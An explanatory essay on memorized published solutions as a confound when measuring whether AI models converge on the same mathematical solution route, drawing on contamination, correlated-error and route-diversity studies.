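# Memorized published solutions as a confound in measuring whether AI models converge on one route

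## What a route is and how a published solution can make models agree

Researchers who compare AI language models (programs trained on very large bodies of text) sometimes ask whether the models converge, meaning that different models solve the same problem in the same way. Mathematics suits this question because many problems have several valid derivations that a reader can list and tell apart. But worked solutions to well-known problems have circulated for years, and a model may have learned one in training. This is a confound because, when several models solve a problem the same way, each may have reasoned its way to that method, or all of them may have learned it from one published solution.

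A small example is a problem from the 2019 AMC 10A, a multiple-choice contest that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets for school students. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes that differ only in colour. How many different towers of 8 cubes can the child build?

The tower uses eight of the nine cubes, so a solver can split the count by the colour of the cube left out, a method contest solvers call casework. If that cube is red, the tower has 1 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, which can be stacked in $\frac{8!}{1!\,3!\,4!} = 280$ ways. We divide by the factorials because swapping two cubes of the same colour doesn't change how the tower looks. If the cube left out is blue, the count is $\frac{8!}{2!\,2!\,4!} = 420$, and if it is green, the count is $\frac{8!}{2!\,3!\,3!} = 560$. The total is 280 + 420 + 560 = 1260.

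A shorter solution puts the spare cube on top of the tower. The colours in an eight-cube tower determine the colour of the spare cube, so each eight-cube tower extends to exactly one nine-cube tower. Removing the top cube from any nine-cube tower gives back a legal eight-cube tower. The two kinds of tower therefore match one to one (a bijection), and the answer is the number of arrangements of all nine cubes, $\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!} = 1260$.

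A *route* is the decisive idea or method by which a solution reaches its answer, apart from wording, notation and layout, so casework and the bijection are different routes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares four models on problems including the tower problem, similarly distinguishes solutions by their "decisive reasoning move". Deciding whether two routes differ takes judgement. For example, one solution to the tower problem by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 starts from all $3^8 = 6561$ ways to colour eight positions, subtracts the colourings that use too many cubes of some colour, adds back the overlaps and gets 1260. Yang and colleagues classify this as casework. A stricter coder could call it a third route, and the same solution would then count as agreeing with fewer of the other models' solutions.

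*Route agreement* is the chance that two solutions to one problem take the same route. It can be measured between two models or between two runs of one model, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose one model uses the bijection in 90% of its runs and casework in the rest. Two of its runs agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model with the opposite preference also agrees with itself 82% of the time, but the two models agree with each other only $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. Both models show *funnelling*, which means repeatedly taking one route when several valid routes exist. Two models that chose between the routes by coin toss would agree half the time, so a raw agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many routes there were.

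A *canonical solution* is one so widely published that models have probably met it in training, often many times. The bijection is an example. *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, a page on Art of Problem Solving, the best-known website for contest mathematics, lists it first under the heading "Clever Bijection", followed by casework and four video solutions. The contest-preparation site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh gives only the bijection in *2019 AMC 10A Problem 17*, and repeats it in Chinese in *2019 AMC 10A 第 17 题* and in Spanish in *2019 AMC 10A Problema 17*. Random Math's *problem 17*, which credits its solutions to the MAA, starts with casework and then adds the bijection. Casework is therefore canonical too, and a model that picks it may also be repeating something it learned, so memory can't be ruled out even when models take different routes.

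*Contamination* is the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data. *Recall* is when a model produces a particular route because it learned that solution, or a near copy of it, in training. Contamination doesn't always lead to recall, since a model may have had the solution in its training data and still work the problem out. Yang and colleagues concede that canonical solutions to their contest problems may have been in the models' training data, and that this could inflate the number of familiar strategies the models reproduce.

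### Four explanations for a shared route

Suppose five models from five companies all solve the tower problem using the bijection. All five may have learned it from the same published solution. If so, their agreement reflects what the archives contain, and they would agree even if none of them could have found the bijection alone.

The problem itself may favour the route. The bijection needs one fraction where casework needs three, so a solver that finds both and picks the shorter solution will use the bijection. The preference is not overwhelming here, because the contest's wording ("One cube will be left out") prompts solvers to ask which colour is left out, which leads straight to casework. Other problems have only one practical route, so any solvers will almost inevitably agree on it.

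Training may also have given the models the same general habits, even if none of them ever met this problem. The best illustration comes from logic puzzles rather than proofs. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models from three families puzzles in which five entities take five values and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six valid assignments. Although any valid assignment would do, each model tended to return one default. Pairs of the three main models shared that default on 63–81% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% if one model in each pair had picked at random. Hou and Tang could often predict the default with a simple search rule, which starts with the entity that has the fewest values left and tries values in the order the prompt states them. When they reversed that order, the answers changed accordingly. They measured the models' answers, not their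 routes, and they offer the rule as a description of outputs, without claiming that the models compute answers this way. Still, models from different developers converged on solutions that were hardly canonical.

Finally, each model may have searched, weighed alternatives and arrived at the bijection separately. This is presumably what people have in mind when agreement impresses them. But separate search alone doesn't reliably produce agreement. If five solvers each chose independently between two equally attractive routes, all five would choose the same one only one time in sixteen. Something has to bias the searches toward the same route, and the obvious candidates are features of the problem that favor that route and habits the models share.

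Models can also agree for different reasons. One model may recall the bijection while another derives it. A third may have learned the trick of adding back the missing piece from a dozen similar counting problems, which falls somewhere between recalling a near copy and having a habit.

### Why the explanation matters

Some people treat agreement between models as confirmation, and some evidence supports this for answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had several independently trained models each solve a problem once, then used their most common answer to choose among twelve candidate solutions. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a harder contest in the same American series, this method picked a correct answer 56.7% of the time, the highest rate possible with those candidates. A majority vote over repeated attempts by a single model was correct 36.7% of the time. Liu's explanation is that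 models agree when they are right but tend to give different answers when they are wrong. The method cannot help when every model gives the same wrong answer, which happened on none of the AIME problems, 4% of a larger olympiad set, and 14% of a ten-option multiple-choice test, where fewer wrong answers are possible.

Liu counted answers, though, and agreement on an answer is weaker evidence when the models share a route. A mistake in the matching argument would rarely give the same wrong total as a mistake in the three-case sum, so when two models reach 1260 by different routes, each result is some evidence for the other. Five models that repeat a bijection from one archive add little evidence beyond the archive itself, and would repeat any mistake in it.

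Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put numbers on the loss. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better and measured how far the judges' errors went together. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry roughly as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten open-weight judges (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) had $\rho \approx 0.21$, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had $\rho = 0.56$ and were worth about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause. On the dataset behind these figures, correcting for how hard the open-weight judges found each item left the average correlation among the strong judges almost unchanged, so general difficulty does not seem to account for it.

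Other people read agreement as a warning that models share blind spots. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that was entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both scored its proofs at about 32 points out of 42, but the official graders gave 30. The whole gap came from two problems where both the verifier and the jury had given credit to flawed proofs. A wider survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that when two models on the HELM leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Accurate models did so more often than weak ones.

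The causes of such errors are still mostly guesswork. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made strongly correlated errors on 568 forecasting questions (r between 0.74 and 0.82), and suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found that fifteen models erred in the same direction on the same estimation questions. They write that the correlations "do not identify the cause", because similar training text, the nature of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would each produce them. They were able to test the answer key, and it was not the main source.

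If models agree because of a published solution, their agreement should weaken on problems that have none, whereas agreement that comes from shared habits should carry over to new problems, where nobody yet has an answer to check the models against.

### How one solution reaches many models

Models from different companies can share a source even if the companies exchange nothing, because textbooks, contest archives and forums are available to anyone who gathers training text. Some researchers have documented how they turn such pages into training data, but the existence of a page does not mean that a given model trained on it.

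Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, started from 1,076,712 discussion topics on the Art of Problem Solving forum. They used one model to discard topics without a mathematical question, Meta's Llama 3.1 to extract each question and the replies that solve it, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to rewrite every reply as a full step-by-step solution. This produced about 650,000 question-and-answer pairs. In one of their examples, a forum user solves $2^{2^x} + 1 = 17y$ in three sentences, using the fact that powers of 2 repeat with period 8 modulo 17. Qwen's version follows the same route in eight numbered steps, with mostly new wording. The usual contamination filter misses such rephrased copies because it checks for a run of matching words (ten in a row, for this training set). Other collections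 draw on the same website. Project Numina's *AoPS* dataset, according to its description, contains 80,661 competition problems with solutions from the site's wiki and forums.

Developers also train models on solutions written by other models. For *Nemotron-Math* (2025), Du, Toshniwal and colleagues at NVIDIA had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write 7.5 million solutions to problems from Art of Problem Solving and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on them. They kept only solutions that reached the expected answer. Where the forum gave no answer, or where all sixteen of gpt-oss's attempts in its most thorough mode disagreed with the forum's answer, they used the majority answer from those attempts instead. A check by hand suggested that the replaced forum answers were mostly noisy or incomplete, so the change probably improved the data. It also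 meant that, for these problems, the Qwen3 models learned from solutions selected to match gpt-oss's own majority answer. Moshkov and colleagues similarly trained one of the models in their olympiad system on proofs that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro had written for Art of Problem Solving problems.

More solutions to a problem do not necessarily mean more routes. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) screened OpenThoughts3, a training set with sixteen solutions to each mathematics problem, down to 1,600 problems and asked a model to judge how varied the solutions were. For 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. Ju and colleagues attribute part of the sameness in models' reasoning to the common practice of training on a single solution per problem, but for that 58%, training on up to sixteen solutions would still expose a model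 to only one route. A Qwen model taught by gpt-oss and a Nemotron model taught by DeepSeek could both have gotten the same route from one forum thread, if their teachers had learned it there.

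## Why agreement alone cannot tell recall from reasoning

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why measuring agreement isn't enough to determine its source. Suppose a problem has four valid routes, one of them canonical, and two models solve it separately.

In Case A, each model recalls the canonical route with probability 0.6. Otherwise it reasons, and is equally likely to arrive at any of the four routes. Since the canonical route is one of the four, its total share is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$, and each other route has a share of $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$. In Case B, the models recall nothing. They reason every time, but their reasoning favours the canonical route, perhaps because it is the shortest, and the four shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. In both cases the chance that the two models take the same route is

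$$0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52.$$

If every run is a fresh draw, any set of results, however large, is exactly as probable in Case A as in Case B, so more data of the same kind doesn't help. Mixtures of recall and reasoning fit equally well. For example, models that recall the canonical route in 30% of runs and reason their way to it in 57% of the rest also end up with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With suitable preferences among routes when reasoning, any recall rate from zero to 0.7 produces the same shares.

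The cases produce different agreement rates once recall is impossible, for instance because the problem is new. The models in Case A then choose evenly among four routes, so their agreement falls to $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$. In Case B it stays at 0.52, and in the mixture it falls to about 0.39.

This comparison assumes that removing the chance of recall does not change which routes the models prefer when they reason. That may be false, because a new problem can make a route easier or harder to find. Suppose the canonical route is clumsier on the new problem, and the shares in Case B become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Agreement drops to 0.28 although no model was recalling a solution, and a researcher could mistake the drop for lost recall. Conversely, if the new problem strongly favours one route, the models in Case A could agree as often as before, and the researcher could miss that they had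 been recalling a solution.

### When recall varies by problem

Case A treats recall as a lottery on every attempt. It is probably more realistic to suppose that a model knows the published solutions to some problems and not to others. Say both models recall the canonical route on the same 60% of problems, and choose evenly among four routes on the rest. They always agree on the problems they know and agree a quarter of the time on the others, so their pooled agreement is

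$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.70.$$

Each model still takes the canonical route 70% of the time. Agreement is higher than 0.52 only because the models have memorized the same solutions. If each had memorized solutions to an independent random 60% of the problems, agreement would be 0.52 again, and if the memorized sets overlapped as little as possible, it would be 0.40.

Problems with only one natural route can produce the same gap between 0.52 and 0.70 as recall does. Suppose the models recall nothing, 60% of the problems have a single route that any competent solver finds, and the other 40% have four routes that the models choose equally often. Agreement is again 0.70. Running each model many times on each problem wouldn't help, because under both explanations the runs would all take the same route on 60% of the problems and vary on the rest. Telling the explanations apart requires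 outside information about which problems have only one natural route, perhaps from people who solve them without having seen the published solutions.

### Why shared errors are stronger evidence

A teacher who suspects two students of copying looks at their wrong answers, because students who work alone often write the same right ones. The same reasoning applies to models. If two models learned from the same source, a feature of one's solution will very likely appear in the other's. If the second model worked separately, the probability of a match is the share of independent solvers who produce that feature. A match on a correct route that 70% of solvers would take anyway is about 1.4 times as likely with a common source as without one, so it is hardly evidence of copying. A match on a slip that only 1% of solvers would make is about 100 times as likely with a common source.

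If a web page on the tower problem misprinted the middle case as 240 instead of 420, and so gave the total as 1080, two models that both wrote 240 and 1080 would almost certainly have learned it from that page or a copy of it. But both models might instead answer 362,880, which is $9 \times 8 \times \dots \times 2$, the number of towers if the solver forgets that cubes of the same colour look alike. If 40% of independent solvers made this mistake, a match would be only 2.5 times as likely with a common source as without one, so it would be weak evidence that the models learned the answer from the same place.

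Test designers write some wrong answers to be tempting. *ADAGE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of analogical reasoning, includes some wrong options that nearly match the right one and others drawn at random. On the Arabic version, near matches accounted for 34.4% of the models' errors and random options for 26.9%, and models that missed the same question tended to choose the same wrong option. On the Amharic version, where the models scored close to chance, the errors were spread almost evenly. This suggests that a well-designed wrong answer misleads a model only if the model can interpret the question fairly well, which may be part of why accurate models share more errors than weak ones.

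Shared errors can also have more mundane causes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, without which only a smaller excess remained. A wrong answer key can also make two correct answers look like a shared error. However, when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 5.5% of items with suspect keys, the models' average error per item changed by only 5.3%.

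The most useful errors for studying routes would be ones that make sense only as parts carried over from a published solution. Researchers can provoke such errors with hard variants, on which the canonical route no longer works.

### Similarity beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). They compare the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

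$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If the models give the correct option average probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each question has $k$ options, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}.$$

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option, assuming their errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive value means they agree more often.

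Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The marks correlated strongly with the similarity between the judge and the model being marked, at 0.84 on average. Some of that reflects accuracy, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. In one example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

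Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that CAPA rose with accuracy, so the better models made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models from other developers, to exclude similarity that comes from training one model on another's outputs or from further training an older model. This helps, but developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models. NVIDIA's researchers, for example, trained Qwen3 models on solutions by gpt-oss. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend, and they leave its cause open.

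The illustration above, applied to a four-option test with "correct option" in place of "canonical route", shows why correcting for accuracy doesn't remove the effect of a shared source. Two models that each recall 60% of the answers and guess the rest are 70% accurate, so their expected agreement is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3 = 0.52$. If they recall answers independently, their observed agreement is also 0.52, and CAPA is 0 even though most of their correct answers came from memory. If they recall the same 60%, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is $0.18/0.48 = 0.375$. But CAPA is also 0.375 if the models recall nothing, always work out the same easy 60%, and guess the rest. The correction removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone, but it doesn't show why the models succeed on the same questions.

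A simpler way to allow for accuracy is to ignore correct answers, as Kim and colleagues did in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed evenly among the three wrong options. On a larger Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for even guessing. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more than even guessing would predict.

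However, uniform guessing is a low baseline for agreement if some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that independent solvers who miss a question with three distractors choose the wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two of them will pick the same one 54% of the time with no common source, which is close to HELM's 60%.

Some of Kim and colleagues' results do suggest common origins. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with about 8, after controlling for accuracy and other features. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. The average pair agrees 60% of the time, so tempting wrong options can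 hardly explain that figure. But the two models might be built on one underlying model or trained on the same outputs, and neither would show that they had learned a particular published solution.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to correct for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match, then combined this with the pair's own error rates to calculate an expected level of shared failure. The pairs still failed together more than expected. On a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 the maximum, the excess averaged about 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the least similar. They measured similarity of writing by how much better a program could compress two models' answers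 together than separately, after adjusting for character frequency.

The writing samples came from open-ended prompts unrelated to the test questions, so the result suggests that general similarity between models matters, in addition to whatever they remember about particular questions. But if all 38 models had learned the same wrong answer from the same page, then in a comparison of any two, the other 36 would make that answer look tempting, and the correction would remove the agreement that came from the shared source.

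All these studies measured answers to test questions, and none compared routes. Goel and colleagues leave similarity measures for free-text answers and reasoning to future work.

### A dispute about conventions

The closest thing to a direct argument over recall and reasoning concerns a game rather than a mathematics problem. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five interactions, and its instructions described a two-player game and didn't mention a wider group. Populations of all four models tested eventually settled on one letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Some letters won more often than others,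 even for models whose individual copies had shown no significant preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues concluded that conventions had emerged spontaneously.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, answered that the models may have recognised the game. Many published studies describe how people converge in coordination games, and a model trained on them could reproduce what it had learned. "Observationally equivalent" means that both explanations predict the same behaviour, as in Cases A and B. To test whether models knew the game, Barrie and Törnberg described it ten times to each of 14 models and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Many also predicted convergence, though less reliably. Barrie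 and Törnberg think that disguising the game with unfamiliar symbols wouldn't solve the problem, because models could still recognise its structure. They suggest inventing an entirely new game or controlling what goes into the training data.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their study in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointing out that knowing the game doesn't let a model predict which letter will win. When they asked models how many players there were, every response described a two-player game, whereas most published work on naming games involves large populations. They also argue that if the copies rigidly followed the advice to repeat a successful choice, different pairs would lock in different letters, which would hinder group-wide agreement. Their main evidence is that established conventions could change, whereas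 a model replaying a memorised outcome should have stuck with the first winner. A small group of copies that always played a new letter could win over the rest, and some Llama 3.1 populations switched letters without any such group.

That reply seems convincing against the idea that the models had memorised an outcome, but weaker against the idea that they had learned a rule. A model that had learned "play what your recent partners have been playing" from the literature would also converge and follow a determined minority. Barrie and Törnberg's interviews don't settle this either, because they show that the models have information about such games but not that they use it when they play.

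Later experiments have narrowed the dispute a little. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a naming game with no explicit rewards, in which 24 copies of GPT-4o still settled on one of three names. Models can therefore converge without the payoff rule that Barrie and Törnberg's models recognised, though they might still recognise the game without it.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with twelve small open-weight models and at first thought they were retrieving a convention without negotiating. Six of them reached a convention at the earliest point his test could detect. In the five whose records he had kept, the copies matched on the first name in the list from the first interaction. But he had shown every copy the list in the same order. When he gave each copy its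 own random order, copies of those five models still converged on the same name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, so the shared order had hidden some negotiation. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this flaw doesn't affect their study. Bin Tareaf also asked his models whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers predicted none of the behaviour he measured, which is another reason to be careful with the interviews.

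Bin Tareaf got a clearer answer from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people often reject offers below about a third. He changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points for rejecting, which made it better to reject any offer below 40. A model that calculates should therefore reject an offer of 37, while one that repeats the familiar human pattern should accept it. Only one of the twelve models, the reasoning-trained R1-Distill, set its threshold correctly for the new payoffs. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human pattern and earned it fewer points than rejecting them would have. This test works because recall and calculation lead to different choices, whereas in the naming game and in Cases A and B they mostly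 lead to the same one.

### Is applying a learned technique recall?

Barrie and Törnberg and their critics also disagree about what should count as recall. A model that learned the bijection from the tower problem might later be asked how many strings of nine 0s and 1s contain an even number of 1s. The first eight digits determine the ninth, so the answer is $2^8 = 256$. This question doesn't involve cubes, but the decisive idea is the same, since in both problems the other pieces determine the last one. A model that had seen this idea in many solutions might use it here without having seen the question.

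On one view this is reasoning, because the model had to notice that a technique fits a problem that looks quite different from the ones it learned on, much as people do when they use induction on a new theorem. Flint Ashery and colleagues take a similar position on the naming game. They write that even if a model used prior knowledge to conclude that it should repeat a successful choice, this would be "a natural inference" from the prompt, and the model would still have to adapt to what its partners did.

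On the other view, the model is recalling something at a more general level. Barrie and Törnberg count it as leakage when a model matches a description to what it already knows about coordination games, even if it has never seen that exact game. They mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in such games, and call this "a human form of 'data leakage'". One could object that if studying economics counts as leakage, so does most education.

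In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test data, which is contamination, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the kind of task in a test when training the model. They don't regard the second practice as cheating, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models and claims about new abilities. Similarly, teaching a model a technique that suits contest problems is a legitimate way to improve its mathematics, but it can make models agree because they were taught the same technique.

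Whether to count using a learned technique as recall or reasoning depends partly on the purpose. When testing whether a model can solve new problems, it seems fair to credit it for using a technique well. But a shared technique is a problem either way for treating agreement as independent confirmation, because the models may have learned to misuse it in the same way.

Whether a learned technique counts as recall or reasoning also affects how to read a test that removes recall. Suppose that half of the 0.6 in Case A came from remembering a near copy and half from a learned technique. On a new problem where the technique still applies, only the technique's half would remain. If the models otherwise chose evenly, the canonical route's share would be 0.475, and agreement would fall from 0.52 to about 0.32 instead of 0.25. The extra 0.07 of agreement would be reasoning if techniques count as reasoning,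 or recall that the test failed to remove if they count as recall.

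## Comparing models' routes on problems with published solutions

To measure how often models take the same route, a researcher has to judge whether the solutions match in many pairs. People can do this for a few hundred pairs, but larger comparisons need a program. The easiest programs to write compare wording, which is a poor indicator of whether two solutions take the same route.

### Telling a new route from new wording

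Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in any of three ways: their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), how they set up the problem (such as introducing an auxiliary function or substituting directly), or their viewpoint (such as coordinates or classical geometry). Casework and the bijection therefore count as different approaches to the tower problem, because they set up the count differently. This criterion is slightly looser than Yang and colleagues' "decisive reasoning move", since two solutions could be set up differently and still depend on the same decisive idea.

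To check that people could apply the definition, Lee and colleagues took 20 problems from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, and picked four pairs of model-written solutions to each. They judged that two of the four pairs shared an approach and two did not. Two annotators from a pool of 17 then labelled each pair without seeing those judgments, and they agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs. If they had labelled at random, they would have agreed on about 40. Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, so on problems like the tower problem, measured route agreement depends a good deal on who labels the solutions.

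They compared these labels with two common measures of how different two texts are. The first lists every pair of adjacent words in each solution. If $G(A)$ and $G(B)$ are the two lists, the distance is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|G(A) \cap G(B)|}{|G(A) \cup G(B)|},$$

which is 0 when the lists are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common. The second uses an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a vector meant to capture its meaning, and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Both measures made mistakes in both directions. In one example, solutions A and B both use the discriminant of a quadratic but differ in the details of the algebra, while solution C uses another method in much the same notation as B. Both measures put A and B further apart than B and C.

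Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when they take different routes, because they restate the same conditions, define the same quantities and present the answer in the same format. Lee and colleagues scored this overlap for each annotated problem, and the median was 61%. On problems with above-median overlap, both measures were much worse at separating approaches.

Paraphrase causes the opposite mistake, making solutions that share an approach look different. When the researchers had solutions rewritten without changing the approach, small changes such as turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$ moved same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs. Changing the whole presentation, for example from terse to wordy, added little more distance.

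A recalled solution may be worded differently from its source. Training sets such as Mahdavi and colleagues' contain forum solutions that a model has reworded. Two models trained on different rewrites of one solution could recall the same route in different words, and a measure that compares wording would score their solutions as diverse. Low word overlap between two models' solutions is therefore weak evidence that the models reasoned separately.

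For larger comparisons, Lee and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to group all the correct solutions to a problem by approach. Early versions of the prompt produced too many groups because GPT-5.2 separated solutions that differed only in notation or an extra checking step. The final prompt lists differences to ignore and instructs GPT-5.2 to merge groups when in doubt. This seems sensible, but GPT-5.2 will then tend to err towards finding agreement.

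The judge matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which both annotators had agreed. It therefore matched only 6 of the other 16, where the annotators had disagreed and Lee and colleagues had settled the label themselves. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which they used as a second judge, also scored 85%, but it matched about 57 of the clear pairs and 11 of the disputed ones. Sixteen pairs are too few to rank the judges, but two judges with the same overall score can evidently differ on which solutions take the same route.

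Lee and colleagues tested five measures on pairs of solution sets, using the judge's groups as a reference. Each set held four solutions, and one set in each pair covered exactly one more approach than the other. They checked how often each measure gave the more varied set the higher score, which a random measure would do half the time. The paired sets covered one and two approaches in Tier 1, two and three in Tier 2, and three and four in Tier 3. All five measures did well in Tier 1 and much worse in Tiers 2 and 3, including two designed for mathematics (a count of distinct equations and Reasoning Path Divergence, Ju and colleagues' step-by-step comparison). A surface measure might therefore detect that a model has started to give one route every time, but it would probably miss a canonical route gradually replacing two or three others.

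To find problems with more than one practical route, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for four approaches to each problem, had the small model Qwen3-4B try to carry them out, and kept problems where at least three distinct approaches led to a correct answer. Only 9 of the 1,319 school word problems in GSM8K passed, compared with about a third of the MATH training problems and 328 of the 675 problems in the harder OlympiadBench. So if models always took the same route on GSM8K, that would be almost no evidence about memorization. The filter has its own bias, though, since GPT-5.2 may propose mostly published approaches from its training data.

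Once solutions are in groups, it is possible to calculate *approach coverage*, the expected number of distinct routes among $N$ correct solutions, written cov@N. If a model has produced $M$ correct solutions to a problem, of which $n_i$ take route $i$, the estimate is

$$\text{cov@}N = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right).$$

The fraction is the chance that a random draw of $N$ solutions misses route $i$. For a model whose routes have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, cov@16 is about 3.4 when $M$ is large. Cases A and B both have these shares, so coverage is no better than agreement for distinguishing recall from reasoning. On 150 problems, cov@16 was 2.3 for the base model Qwen2.5-3B, and it fell after further training with reinforcement learning.

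Coverage measures the variety of routes within one model. Two models that each use a single route both have a coverage of 1, whether or not they use the same route, so coverage can't replace comparing the models with each other.

### Four models and 217 published strategies

Yang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They took 80 problems from the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME contests and sorted the solutions on Art of Problem Solving into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. They then gave four models two prompts per problem, one asking for a solution and the other for "MULTIPLE DISTINCT strategies". The table shows accuracy on the first prompt and the valid strategies found with the second.

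| Model | Correct when asked for one solution | Published strategies found (of 217) | Valid strategies not in the published set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 150 (69%) | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 130 (60%) | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 128 (59%) | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 100 (46%) | 10 |

Together the models found 175 of the published strategies, or 81%. They did best in algebra, where they missed one of 37, and worst in geometry, where they missed 15 of 53. Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, matched each solution to the published strategies, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. People also checked a sample of the cases where the coders had agreed, and chose the same label 85% of the time.

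Yang and colleagues interpret the gap between accuracy and strategy counts as a lack of flexibility. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the 217 strategies are the combined work of a community of contributors, while each model had one attempt at listing its strategies. No individual person did the same task, so we don't know whether a strong contest solver would list more strategies in one sitting than Gemini did.

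A single run misses some of the strategies a model can produce. On a subset of 20 problems with 55 published strategies, the researchers ran the prompts twice more. DeepSeek's total rose from 28 strategies to 36 and then 38, and GPT's from 28 to 34 and then 35. Over the two reruns, Gemini's total rose from 35 to 39 and Claude's from 25 to 30. The second rerun added no more than three strategies for any model. More runs would probably add a few more, but at this rate no model would soon reach 55.

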